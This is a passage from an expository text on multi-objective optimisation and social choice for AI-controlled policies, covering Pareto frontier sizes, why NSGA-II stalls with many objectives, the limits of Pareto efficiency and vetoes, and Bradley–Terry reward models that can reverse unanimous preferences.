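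Everyone's weights were non-negative, so the problem would be no harder than one with six objectives, even with a million respondents. Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the weights to get a single objective. When utilities are weighted sums, maximising this objective is the same as maximising the respondents' average utility.

The average depends on how the weights are scaled. In the study's method, the squares of each person's weights add up to 1. Someone who cares about only one outcome has a total weight of 1, while someone who cares equally about all six has a total of about 2.4 and so counts for more in the average. If each person's weights added up to 1 instead, both totals would be 1.

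Averaging also hides disagreement among respondents. With the weights rescaled to add up to 1, the average weight was 0.37 for years of life gained and 0.04 for distance. The transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients, whose blood type or antibodies make a match harder to find, had an average weight of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16. Since no weight can be negative, some respondents must have given it a weight far above 0.10.

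Zilberstein and colleagues then trained a policy to maximise the averaged objective and tested it in a simulation based on real 2019 data. The policy achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy and 92% for a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years of life. These scores all use the average weights, so they don't show how well the trained policy serves any particular respondent.

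The new policy does better than the current one on five of the six outcomes, but hearts travel an average of 731 miles instead of 610, so it doesn't dominate the current policy on the outcomes themselves. It may still dominate the current policy for the respondents, if none of them cares so much about distance that the extra miles outweigh the five gains. The 26 sets of weights are enough to check this.

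The trade-off between the new policy and the simple rule is clearer. The simple rule gains slightly more years of life per heart (10.21 versus 10.10) but gives transplants to a smaller share of socio-economically disadvantaged patients (60.8% versus 66.2%). Someone who cares only about years of life would prefer the simple rule, but the new policy does better on the averaged objective.

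## What a full frontier costs and why the search for it stalls

A common way to handle conflicting objectives is to compute the whole frontier, or a representative part of it, and let someone choose a policy from it. The computation this takes depends mainly on the number of objectives, *m*. If every stakeholder counts as a separate objective, *m* equals the number of stakeholders, *n*. It is smaller if stakeholders fall into groups that agree, or if they all want more of the same few features.

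### How large a frontier can be

Suppose there are m stakeholders and each one's utility can take q different values. If two different points on the frontier gave the same utilities to all but one stakeholder, the point that gave that stakeholder more would dominate the other. Each combination of utilities for the first m − 1 stakeholders therefore occurs at most once on the frontier, so the frontier has at most $q^{m-1}$ points.

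Bazgan, Jamain and Vanderpooten give the exact maximum number of non-dominated points in *On the number of non-dominated points of a multicriteria optimization problem*. If each stakeholder's utility is a whole number from 0 to q − 1, the maximum is the number of utility vectors whose total is halfway between the lowest and highest totals, rounded down. None of these vectors dominates another, because a dominating vector would have a higher total, and no larger set of vectors has this property. With ten possible values, as on a scale from 1 to 10, the maximum is 670 points for four stakeholders, about 432 million for ten and about $10^{999{,}996}$ for a million.

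Ordinary rationing can reach this maximum. Suppose four districts have nine power lines each, the grid controller can supply only 18 of the 36 lines, and each district cares only about how many of its own lines stay on. There are 670 ways to divide the 18 lines, and all of them are efficient because one district can gain a line only if another loses one. Bazgan and colleagues use this kind of construction to prove that the maximum can occur, and they find similar cases in standard problems such as choosing the shortest route.

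With few objectives, the frontier can be far smaller than the set of options. In another of their examples, a planner must connect 101 places with as few links as possible, and each link has three costs between 0 and 10. There are $101^{99}$ possible networks, but the frontier has at most about 750,000 points.

These counts leave out lotteries. Once lotteries are allowed, the frontier usually contains infinitely many points, so an analyst can describe its shape or approximate it but cannot list every point.

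### What an approximation costs

A set of policies is an approximate frontier with relative error ε if, for every available policy P, it contains one that gives every stakeholder at least $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ of what P gives them. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis pointed out in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources* (2000) that, under very general conditions, such a set of polynomial size exists for any ε above zero. Its size grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size and of 1/ε, but the power depends on the number of objectives.

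To see why, divide each stakeholder's range of utilities into bands whose upper end is 1 + ε times their lower end. For each combination of bands for the first m − 1 stakeholders, keep the policy that is best for the last stakeholder. Any other policy with the same combination is at most 1 + ε times as good for the first m − 1 stakeholders and no better for the last one. If utilities run from L to U, the number of policies kept is at most about

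$$\left(\frac{\ln(U/L)}{\ln(1+\varepsilon)}\right)^{m-1}.$$

With utilities from 1 to 10 and an error of 10%, each stakeholder needs 25 bands. The limit is 15,625 policies for four stakeholders and about 3.8 trillion for ten. Halving the error roughly doubles the number of bands, which multiplies the limit by about 8 for four stakeholders and about 500 for ten.

The actual number can be much lower. In the running example, C alone is an approximate frontier with an error of two-thirds, because no policy gives any group more than 1.67 times what C gives it. But with an error of 10%, we need all five policies.

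Finding the smallest approximate frontier is itself hard. *Approximate Pareto sets of minimal size for multi-objective optimization problems*, by Bazgan, Jamain and Vanderpooten, gives a method for two objectives that returns a set at most three times as large as necessary, provided a suitable subroutine is available. It also shows that for the knapsack problem with m objectives, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor better than m + 1 unless P = NP.

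### Trying every set of weights

Another way to map the frontier is to give each stakeholder a weight, find the policy with the highest weighted sum of utilities, and repeat this with other weights. The weights usually come from a grid on which each set of weights adds up to 1. If the weights move in steps of one tenth, each grid point divides ten tenths among m stakeholders, so the grid has $\binom{m+9}{10}$ points.

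| Objectives | Grid points |
|---|---|
| 3 | 66 |
| 4 | 286 |
| 10 | 92,378 |
| 20 | about 20 million |
| 100 | about 4.3 × 10¹³ |
| 1,000,000 | about 2.8 × 10⁵³ |

Each grid point requires a separate optimisation, but many optimisations return the same policy. In the running example, 286 optimisations produce only five distinct policies.

With a million stakeholders, each grid point gives positive weight to at most ten people and zero weight to at least 999,990. The grid therefore doesn't include equal weights for everyone. The coarsest evenly spaced grid that includes them has steps of one millionth and about $10^{602{,}056}$ points.

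### How evolutionary search loses its direction

Evolutionary algorithms try to find the frontier without going through every set of weights. They keep a *population* of candidate policies, create variations on them, and discard the less promising ones. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, describe NSGA-II (Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II), published in 2002, as the most prominent algorithm of this kind for several objectives. With a population of N policies, each round works as follows:

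1. The algorithm creates N new policies by randomly changing existing ones, usually after mixing pairs of them. Together with the old policies, they form a pool of 2N.
2. It sorts the pool into layers. The first layer contains every policy that no other policy in the pool dominates. The algorithm sets these aside and repeats the test on the rest to form the next layer, until every policy has one.
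3. It keeps whole layers, starting with the first, until the next one no longer fits into a population of N.
4. It fills the remaining places from that layer with the policies that have the largest *crowding distance*, and breaks ties at random.

Crowding distance is meant to keep the population spread out. For each objective, the algorithm sorts the layer's policies and measures the gap between each policy's two neighbours as a share of the whole range. A policy's crowding distance is the sum of these gaps across all objectives. The policies at either end of an ordering have only one neighbour, so the algorithm sets their crowding distance to infinity.

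With two objectives, dominance usually pushes worse policies into lower layers, and they soon drop out. With many objectives, almost every policy is in the first layer. For 200 policies and 20 stakeholders with independent utilities, the expected number of pairs in which one policy dominates the other is only 0.04. Sorting then has no effect, and survival depends only on crowding distance, which measures how unusual a policy is rather than how good it is.

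Suppose the pool contains policies A to E and the algorithm has to keep three. A, D and E are each some group's favourite, so all three have infinite crowding distance. C's is about 2.4 and B's is about 1.9. The algorithm therefore discards B and C, even though C is the only policy that gives every group at least 5.

With more stakeholders, even this preference for extremes disappears. If preferences are independent, each policy in a pool of 200 has a 1% chance of being the best or worst for any one person. With 1,000 people, there is less than a 1% chance that even one of the 200 policies is neither best nor worst for anyone. Practically every policy then has infinite crowding distance, so the algorithm discards half the pool at random.

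### Why three objectives are already too many

Crowding distance can also fail with far fewer stakeholders. Zheng and Doerr give an example with five policies and four objectives:

| Objective | V | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99 | 101 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Second | 101 | 99 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 99 | 101 | 100 |
| Fourth | 200 | 200 | 101 | 99 | 100 |

Z is unlike the others, V and W are nearly identical, and so are X and Y. Selecting by a good measure of variety would keep Z and drop one member of a pair. Yet Z's crowding distance is only 0.08, while each of the others scores at least 0.98 on every objective.

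This happens because the algorithm treats each objective separately. On the first objective, Z looks crowded because its value of 100 lies between 99 and 101. The policies with those values, V and W, are far from Z on the third and fourth objectives, but the calculation for the first objective doesn't include those distances. This can't happen with two objectives, because if no policy dominates another, ordering them from best to worst on one objective orders them from worst to best on the other. Every policy therefore has the same neighbours on both objectives.

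Zheng and Doerr proved that this can stop NSGA-II from ever finding the frontier in a reasonable time. They used OneMinMax, a benchmark in which a policy is a string of b bits divided into m/2 equal blocks. In each block, one objective counts the zeros and another counts the ones. We can picture b switches, each of which gives one unit to one of two opposed stakeholders. Every string is efficient, because the objectives always add up to b. Each block can contain anything from 0 to 2b/m ones, so the frontier has

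$$\left(\frac{2b}{m}+1\right)^{m/2}$$

points.

Many policies tie on each objective. When policies are sorted by an objective, only the first and last in each tied group can have a gap between their neighbours. With b bits and m objectives, at most 4b + 2m policies can therefore have a crowding distance above zero. For 100 bits and four objectives, that is 408 policies, while the frontier has 2,601 points. With ten objectives, the limit is 420 policies, while the frontier has about 4 million points.

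All the other policies have a crowding distance of zero, so the algorithm chooses among them at random. It discards half the pool each round, which leaves many frontier points with no policy representing them. New policies fill some of these gaps, but the next round of deletions opens others.

The theorem covers any fixed even number of objectives from four upwards, and Zheng and Doerr prove the same for a similar benchmark with three. The theorem holds for populations up to any fixed multiple of the frontier's size. With probability close to 1, the population keeps missing a constant fraction of the frontier for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the frontier's size. The proof concerns only how the algorithm chooses survivors, so a better way of creating new policies doesn't help.

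Their experiments with 40 bits and four objectives show the same pattern. The frontier has 441 points, and the populations were 4 to 256 times that size. In runs of 1,000 rounds, coverage rose quickly at first, then levelled off and fluctuated. Larger populations covered only slightly more. With three objectives and a population 16 times the size of the frontier, the pool covered an average of 291 of the 441 points after 1,000 rounds.

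GSEMO, a much simpler algorithm than NSGA-II, found the whole four-objective frontier after evaluating about 88,000 policies on average, while NSGA-II had not found it after 1.76 million. GSEMO keeps one policy for each utility vector that no policy found so far dominates. It therefore never loses a frontier point, but its population grows as large as the frontier.

NSGA-II's difficulty with OneMinMax doesn't arise only because every policy there is efficient. *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (Doerr, Korkotashvili and Krejca, 2024) proves a similar result for a benchmark in which most policies are dominated. Once NSGA-II reaches the frontier, it adds policies at points it already has faster than it finds new points. The first layer soon outgrows the population, and the algorithm starts choosing which of those policies to keep by crowding distance before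 it has covered the frontier. Both results concern artificial problems.

### What newer algorithms repair

NSGA-III, published in 2014, replaces crowding distance with a grid of *reference points*, built like the grid of weights above. The algorithm rescales the objectives and assigns each policy to the reference point whose direction is closest to its own. It then repeatedly picks the reference point with the fewest policies kept so far and keeps one of that point's remaining policies, if there are any. A policy that is alone in its part of the frontier is therefore among the first kept.

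NSGA-III fixes the problem with three objectives. Wietheger and Doerr (2023), in *A Mathematical Runtime Analysis of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III (NSGA-III)*, proved that the algorithm never loses a frontier point once it has found it, and that it finds the complete frontier of the three-objective benchmark with b bits in an expected number of rounds of order b log b. The proof requires somewhat more reference points than frontier points and a population at least as large as the frontier. For 100 bits, the frontier again contains 2,601 policies.

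Other fixes keep most of NSGA-II. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) redefines crowding distance so that a policy far from all others always gets a large value. *Speeding Up the NSGA-II With a Simple Tie-Breaking Rule* (2024) keeps the old definition but breaks ties in favour of policies with rarer utility vectors. Both papers prove that the modified algorithm works on benchmarks with more than two objectives.

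Earlier runtime guarantees for several algorithms grew roughly with the square of the frontier's size. *Near-Tight Runtime Guarantees for Many-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (Wietheger and Doerr, 2024) reduced this to linear growth, apart from small factors, on OneMinMax and some related benchmarks. Little further improvement is possible, because an algorithm has to evaluate at least one policy for every point it finds. The table shows this minimum for OneMinMax with 100 bits, if evaluating a policy takes one second.

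| Objectives | Frontier points | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101 | under 2 minutes |
| 4 | 2,601 | 43 minutes |
| 10 | 4,084,101 | 47 days |
| 20 | about 26 billion | about 820 years |

Parallel computing would shorten these times, but it can't keep up with the growth in the number of points.

The search may also have to store more policies than the frontier contains, because it can collect many that don't dominate each other but aren't efficient. On the benchmark that Doerr and colleagues used, such a set can hold at most $(2b/m+1)^{m-1}$ policies, the same as the general limit of $q^{m-1}$. For 100 bits and four objectives, that limit is 132,651 policies, while the frontier has 2,601 points. Wietheger and Doerr's guarantee for this benchmark grows with the larger number.

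The most recent analyses improve the speed but don't reduce the population size. *Towards a Rigorous Understanding of the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-III* (Opris, 2025) shows that on OneMinMax, a population moderately larger than the frontier needs proportionally fewer rounds, so the extra policies don't waste evaluations. The proof assumes an extremely fine grid of reference points. For 100 bits and four objectives, it requires steps of 1/800, which means about 86 million reference points for a frontier of 2,601 points. A coarser grid may work in practice, but this proof doesn't cover it.

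Opris (2026), in *On the Impact of Crossover in Many-Objective Optimization*, studied a benchmark where reaching some frontier points takes several simultaneous changes. Mixing pairs of policies can make NSGA-III exponentially faster on this benchmark, for certain numbers of required changes. But the analysis assumes a population of at least twice $(2b/m+1)^{m/2}$, which is 5,202 policies for $b=100$ bits and $m=4$ objectives. The algorithm in *Speeding Up the NSGA-II via Dynamic Population Sizes* (2025) saves work early on by starting with four policies and repeatedly doubling the population, but its final population also has to be slightly larger than the frontier.

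A population that represents the whole frontier must contain at least one policy per point, and no repair to the algorithm changes that. Better selection rules prevent the algorithm from losing points, but they don't reduce the number of points.

A smaller population can still cover the frontier sparsely. Deng, Zheng and Doerr (2025) studied this for two-objective OneMinMax in *The First Theoretical Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III*. With 100 bits and 11 reference points, their result guarantees that no gap on the frontier is longer than 22, compared with 10 for perfectly even spacing. Adding policies without adding reference points doesn't improve the guarantee, and equal numbers of both appear to work best.

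With many objectives, even a sparse sample of the frontier is large. The OneMinMax frontier with $m$ objectives has $2^{m/2}$ corners, the points where one side of each opposed pair gets everything. That is 32 corners for ten objectives and about $10^{15}$ for 100.

### Bad policies that almost nothing dominates

Real problems also contain *dominance-resistant solutions*, which are excellent on some objectives and terrible on others. Suppose we add a policy worth (9.9, 0, 0, 0) to the running example. It is nearly as good as A for the 50% group and worthless to everyone else. A dominates it, but B, C, D and E don't, because none of them gives the 50% group more than 7. A lottery over the five original policies can dominate it only by choosing A more than 96% of the time. Until the search finds A or something very close to it, the new policy stays in the first layer.

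NSGA-II makes this worse by ranking the bad policy above a compromise such as C. The algorithm gives infinite crowding distance to both the best and the worst policy on each objective, and the bad policy is the worst in the pool for three groups. NSGA-II may then use the bad policy as a starting point for new ones.

A search can retain a solution that is close to the best achievable combination on ν of the objectives but could improve on the others without getting worse on any. Zheng, Deng and Wang (2025), in *Weak Pareto Boundary*, measure how hard such a solution is to remove by the chance that a randomly drawn outcome dominates it. The lower this chance, the longer the solution is likely to remain. In their calculations for three to five objectives, halving the solution's distance from that best combination cuts the chance to roughly $1/2^{\nu}$ of what it was, or one-sixteenth when ν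 is four. A solution that has closed the distance completely is almost impossible to remove by random sampling.

They also tested existing evolutionary algorithms on new problems designed to produce such solutions, and none did well on all of the problems. Replacing crowding distance therefore does not fully solve the problem, because the difficulty starts with dominance.

Allowing a small error reduces the number of policies the frontier needs. A policy worth (10.1, 0, 0, 0) would be efficient in the running example, because no other policy gives the 50% group as much. But an approximate frontier with an error of 1% can leave it out and keep A, since 10 is within 1% of 10.1 and A is better for everyone else.

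### Recognising a stalled run

Several measurements can show that a search is no longer making useful progress:

- Nearly the whole pool is in the first layer, and new policies rarely dominate old ones. Zheng and Doerr cite earlier experiments by Robin Purshouse and Peter Fleming in which the non-dominated share of the population quickly rose to 100%. This isn't conclusive, because it also happens when a search has reached the frontier.

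- Most policies competing for the last places have the same crowding distance, whether zero or infinite. The algorithm is then choosing survivors mostly at random.

- The population loses non-dominated utility vectors that it had already found. Detecting this requires a separate archive, since the population keeps no record of what it has lost.

- The number of different non-dominated utility vectors levels off and fluctuates, and a much larger population raises it only slightly.

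- Many policies drop out if a rival may be 1% worse for some stakeholders and still count as dominating. This suggests that dominance-resistant solutions have filled the population.

- The population keeps changing, but neither the best average utility nor the best result for the worst-off stakeholder improves. A search can also spread along the frontier without improving either number, so this is a warning only if coverage has stopped growing too.

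With three or four objectives, finding a frontier of a few thousand points is feasible, and switching from crowding distance to reference points may be enough to do it. With 20 or more, even a problem as simple as OneMinMax has billions of points to find, however good the selection rule is. It then makes more sense to decide what counts as a good compromise and search directly for a policy that fits.

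## What Pareto efficiency can and cannot justify

Suppose a grid company defends its controller's policy by showing that the policy is Pareto-optimal. The strength of this defence depends on what share of bad policies would also be Pareto-optimal. With 1,000 random candidates and 20 independent stakeholders, about 999 are Pareto-optimal, so a policy picked at random would almost certainly pass this test. If good policies always pass and bad ones pass 99.9% of the time, passing multiplies the odds that a policy is good by 1/0.999, or about 1.001.

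### Efficient and still indefensible

If a policy is one person's unique favourite, it is Pareto-optimal, however it treats everyone else. A policy of cutting a hospital's power to keep one household's pool warm is Pareto-optimal if that household prefers it to every other policy. A dictator who imposes a unique favourite therefore always chooses a Pareto-optimal policy. If a million people each have a different unique favourite, all million of those policies are Pareto-optimal.

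The economist Amartya Sen remarked that a society can be Pareto-optimal and still be disgusting. His Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), explains how economists came to rely on such a weak test. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins and others persuaded many of their colleagues that comparing one person's utility with another's has no scientific basis. The "new welfare economics" of the 1940s therefore kept only the Pareto criterion, which doesn't require such comparisons. But questions of distribution always involve conflicting interests, and the Pareto criterion can't resolve those conflicts. Sen concludes that judging social welfare requires a further criterion.

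John Quiggin (2015), in *The most misleading definition in economics*, objects to the word "optimal" because it hides this. Wolfert (2026), in *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making*, calls Pareto optimality a filter, not a decision criterion. He also points out that more of a good thing is not always better. Urban density, for example, brings benefits until congestion sets in. A filter that counts extra density as an improvement at every level could discard the plan residents like best, so we should test dominance on people's utilities, not on technical measures.

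An efficient policy isn't necessarily better than an inefficient one, either. In the running example, C dominates a policy worth (5, 5, 6, 5), while nothing dominates A, which is worth (10, 4, 2, 1). Yet the three smaller groups, which make up half the population, all do better under the dominated policy than under A. The dominated policy's inefficiency is a reason to switch to C, but not to A.

### Treating unranked policies as equals

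The *Pareto-extension rule* is the simplest way to get a complete ranking from dominance. It counts two policies as equally good whenever neither dominates the other. It ranks A, B, C, D and E equally, so by this standard the choice among them doesn't matter.

Sen proved around 1970 that some reasonable-looking conditions leave no other rule. Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *A Characterization of Consistent Collective Choice Rules*, and Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Independent, neutral, and monotonic collective choice*, both describe the result as a way around Arrow's impossibility theorem. With at least two people and three policies, the conditions are:

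- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If one policy dominates another, society ranks it higher, and if everyone is indifferent between two policies, so is society.
- Swapping people's names makes no difference (*anonymity*).
- How society ranks two policies depends only on how people rank those two (*independence*).
- Society ranks every pair of policies or declares a tie (*completeness*).
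- If society ranks X strictly above Y and Y strictly above Z, it ranks X strictly above Z (*quasi-transitivity*).

To see why these conditions are so restrictive, suppose that in a population of a million, society can overrule any single objector. Ann prefers Y to Z and Z to X. Ben prefers Z to X and X to Y. Everyone else prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Only Ann objects to ranking X above Y and only Ben objects to ranking Y above Z, so society does both and must also rank X above Z. But Ann and Ben both prefer Z to X. By independence and anonymity, society can therefore overrule any two people. (A similar argument extends this from one pair of policies to all pairs.)

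We can repeat the step with groups in place of Ann and Ben. The number of people society can overrule doubles each time and reaches 500,000 after at most 19 steps. Half the population could then impose its ranking of two policies on the other half, and by anonymity the other half could impose the opposite ranking. This is a contradiction, so society can't overrule even one objector.

The resulting ties are not transitive. B ties with both C and the policy worth (5, 5, 6, 5), yet C dominates that policy. The last condition allows this because it covers only strict rankings. If ties also had to be transitive, Arrow's theorem would rule out every rule that treats people alike.

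We can avoid the forced ties by giving up completeness. Bossert and Suzumura cite a theorem by John Weymark, who required full transitivity but let society leave pairs unranked. With the other conditions kept, the only possible rule is plain Pareto dominance, which leaves A to E unranked. If A and C are equally good, a company that picks A because it is more profitable has done nothing wrong by society's ranking, but if they are unranked, it still owes the other groups a reason.

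We could also use more information than Sen's conditions allow, since they let society consider only the order in which each person ranks policies. If we can compare the sizes of different people's gains and losses, we need not call two policies equal when switching from one to the other would give one group a small gain and another a large loss.

### When one objection is enough

Besides efficiency, some proposals require a policy to be a *Pareto improvement* on a baseline, such as the present situation or a world without the AI system, so that nobody is worse off than under that baseline. This protects individuals much better than efficiency alone does, but it also gives everyone a veto.

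If each of n people independently objects to a policy with probability q, the chance that nobody objects is

$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-qn}.$$

With a million people and an objection rate of 1 in 100,000, the policy's chance of passing is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. Even at an objection rate of 1 in a million, it passes only 37% of the time. With eight billion people, a better-than-even chance requires an objection rate below about 1 in 12 billion.

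Objections may not be independent. If a million people form 100,000 groups of ten whose members always agree, and each group objects with probability 1 in 100,000, the policy passes 37% of the time. Offering more policies also helps a little. If people instead object independently at the same rate, and 1,000 policies attract separate sets of objectors, the chance that at least one passes is about 4%. That chance falls to zero if the same person objects to all of them. In the running example, one member of the 50% group with a baseline of 11 would block all five policies.

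When no policy Pareto-dominates the baseline, the baseline is itself Pareto-optimal. Efficiency then can't show whether acting is better or worse than doing nothing.

### Cederborg's argument

Thomas Cederborg argues that the set of Pareto improvements would be empty for powerful AI systems. He is criticizing a proposal associated with Dalrymple, in which an AI system works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and delegates then negotiate on their behalf. The delegates may consider only actions that leave nobody worse off than they would be without the AI system.

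Cederborg imagines a man called Bob who believes that a powerful AI system has a duty to punish heretics and is unethical if it doesn't. Bob would rather have no AI system than let an unethical one decide the world's fate. Dave, whom Bob considers a heretic, strongly objects to being punished. An AI system that punishes Dave is worse than the baseline for Dave, and one that doesn't is worse than the baseline for Bob, so no AI system is an improvement for both.

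Cederborg argues that Bob's views, though they may be extreme, combine common beliefs. Many people think that someone with the power to act can have a duty to do so, that wrongdoers deserve punishment, and that it matters who ends up in charge. The argument requires only one person like Bob and one like Dave among billions.

One critic replied that people with conflicting wishes can often still make a deal. Suppose nine heretics and one fanatic can share 20 new cakes, and the fanatic dislikes a heretic getting a cake as much as he likes getting one himself. Everyone gains if he gets 11 cakes and each heretic gets one. But the fanatic accepts only if he gets at least as many cakes as the other nine people combined. The veto therefore gives spiteful people a larger share, and Cederborg expects that people who can only just be bought off would dominate the negotiations. Bob can't be bought off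 at all, since nothing else an AI system does would change his judgement of it.

The critic also suggested that Bob might change his views with better information and longer reflection, or that the delegates could choose an AI system that is unable to punish anyone and so has no duty to. Cederborg answered that Bob's view is a value, not a mistaken belief, so new facts needn't change it, and that Bob would see building such a system as another refusal to punish. The critic still thought it only about 20% likely that people like Bob rule out every improvement.

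Nobody knows what people would want after ideal reflection, so the dispute about extrapolated preferences remains open. Cederborg's case is much stronger for people's actual preferences, because it requires only one such person to exist. It is strongest for systems that could decide the world's fate. A grid controller is less likely to provoke objections on principle, but it will still make some people worse off than they are now.

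### Three ways to weaken the veto

The first option is to restrict which preferences count. Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice* discusses what Sen calls "nosy" preferences, which concern how other people live. If we ignore these, Bob's objection disappears, because it is about what happens to Dave.

But ignoring nosy preferences can make us reject an outcome that everyone prefers to the one we choose. In Sen's example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine do so. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, his second choice is to read it himself, and he would least like nobody to read it. If each decides only about his own reading, the libertine reads it and the prude doesn't, although both would have preferred the prude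 to read it.

Excluding nosy preferences like Bob's also excludes kinder ones, such as objecting to a policy because it would leave strangers without heating. Whoever decides which preferences are acceptable has already made much of the policy decision.

Another option is to change the baseline. If the realistic alternative to a proposed AI system is a worse system built by someone else, Bob may prefer the proposal even though he considers both systems unethical. This can remove many objections but probably not all, since the person building the other system may prefer that one. It also gives power to whoever forecasts what would happen otherwise, because a gloomy enough forecast makes almost any policy look like an improvement. Bargaining rules that measure gains from a disagreement point have the same problem.

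A third option is to replace unanimity with a threshold. With an objection rate of 1 in 100,000, a population of a million has ten objectors on average. Allowing up to 20 objectors, or 0.002% of the population, raises the chance of acceptance from 0.005% to 99.8%. Dalrymple's original architecture goes much further and lets a weighted majority approve deployment.

A threshold rule that compares policies with each other, instead of with one baseline, can produce a cycle. Suppose five equal groups rank five policies in the orders ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD. Then 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and so on, until 80% prefer E to A.

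Bossert and Suzumura work out how strict a threshold must be to prevent such cycles for every possible set of rankings. Their rules satisfy anonymity and treat all policies alike, but they may leave pairs unranked and don't have to be quasi-transitive. One policy can rank above another only if the objectors make up less than 1/M of the people who prefer one of the two, where M is the number of policies. If a million people all have a preference, up to 199,999 can object when there are five policies, 999 when there are 1,000 and 99 when there are 10,000. Once there are at least as many policies as people, no objectors are allowed.

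Requiring a complete ranking doesn't remove the problem. Bossert and colleagues cite a theorem by Julian Blau and Rajat Deb for the case where there are at least as many alternatives as people. If society ranks or ties every pair without strict cycles, treats all alternatives alike, and never moves an alternative down because someone came to like it more, at least one person must have a veto. A controller with $2^{100}$ possible policies has far more policies than there are people, so the theorem applies. These are worst-case results, and real preferences may not form cycles, but a threshold that rules out cycles on a shortlist can allow them on a longer list.

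In the running example, the loosest threshold that is safe for five policies is just under 20%. It ranks only one pair, D above E. The two larger groups prefer D, the 15% group is indifferent and the 5% group objects, so objectors are about 6% of those with a preference. The threshold therefore eliminates E, the 5% group's favourite. It depends on the proportion of objectors, not on how much they lose. Here the 5% group loses 5 out of 8, while the 50% group gains only 1.

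### Efficiency as a minimum check

Failing the Pareto test is far more informative than passing it. It is hard to justify keeping a policy that another available policy dominates. Common methods of training AI on people's preferences don't guarantee that the resulting policy will pass the test.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of a chatbot's answers, and a *reward model* learns to give each answer a score. The chatbot then learns to produce answers with high scores. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry method. For every recorded preference of x over y, it adds a penalty of

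$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}\right),$$

where r is the score, and training minimises the total. The penalty is small if x scores far above y and large if the model gets the order wrong.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that the best-fitting model can give the lower score to the answer everyone prefers. They studied linear models, in which a score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. In their example, one group of voters likes both of two features equally, and another group dislikes the first and doesn't care about the second. With suitable numbers of voters in each group, the best fit puts almost all the weight on the first feature. Both groups then gain ε from an answer at (−ε, 2ε) compared with one at (0, 0), for a tiny positive ε, but the model gives it a lower score because it has less of the first feature.

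Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain this with an even simpler case. A single voter ranks three answers, and the model's weights must have a total length of 1, which acts as a budget. Suppose the voter's own weights are (0.1, 1):

| Answer | Features | Voter's value | Score from the best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 0.1 | about 1 |
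| Second | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Third | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.009 | about −0.01 |

The first answer differs greatly from the other two, so the model reduces its total penalty most by putting nearly all its allowed weight on the first feature. The second and third answers are almost identical, so ranking them in the wrong order adds very little to the penalty. With several voters, no explicit limit on the weights is necessary. The voters' disagreements have much the same effect because they penalise large score differences in either direction.

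The violations arise because a model with limited flexibility has to score many answers with the same few parameters. They wouldn't occur if the model could give each answer any score, independently of the others. With complete comparisons, the Bradley–Terry method would then rank answers by *Borda count*, the number of times voters prefer an answer to some other answer. If everyone prefers x to y, then for each voter x beats every answer that y beats, and also beats y, so x has a higher count.

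A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that violations remain possible for polynomial models of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable limit on the networks' parameters. Three voters and two features are enough, but their construction uses more answers as the model becomes more flexible. For polynomials of degree d, it uses d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots.

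For linear models, Hollender and Kraiczy proved that Pareto violations disappear if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two answers in each comparison are always the same distance apart. Even coverage is not enough on its own, since they also found a violation when the distances were unequal. Developers can equalise the distances by rescaling, but covering all directions may require new data.

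These proofs show that violations can happen, but not how often. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured their frequency using data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes statements for groups to deliberate on. In each of 2,710 votes, five people ranked four statements. Nasipuri and colleagues repeatedly sampled 500 votes and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry model to each sample. On average, the model reversed 2.24% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of majority preferences that weren't unanimous.

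They then tried a different method, which allowed a small correction to each statement's score, called *slack*, while fitting the model. The corrected scores had to agree with every unanimous preference and with as many majority preferences as possible without creating cycles. The method penalises both the total slack and any preference that the linear model gets wrong without slack. After fitting, they removed the slack, since it can't be calculated for new statements. The remaining linear model reversed 0.44% of unanimous preferences and 1.7% of the other majority preferences.

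Both models were scored on the votes used to fit them, so they may do worse on new statements. The figures also don't measure how much people lose from each reversal. In the theoretical examples the loss is tiny, because the two answers are nearly the same. Still, the drop from 2.24% to 0.44% shows that most of the standard model's reversals were avoidable.

Five people agree unanimously fairly often, but a million people rarely do, so the same check would catch much less with a million stakeholders. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore consider it more useful when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It is also useful when stakeholders form a few large groups. If a controller in the running example learned the policy worth (5, 5, 6, 5), the check would catch the mistake and the controller's owner could switch to C, but the check would find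 nothing wrong if the controller learned A.

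## Comparing policies without regard to who gets what

Pareto dominance rarely ranks one policy above another in a large population, because anyone who prefers the second policy can block the ranking. We can remove that veto by comparing how many people do well or badly under each policy, ignoring who they are.

### Sorting the utilities

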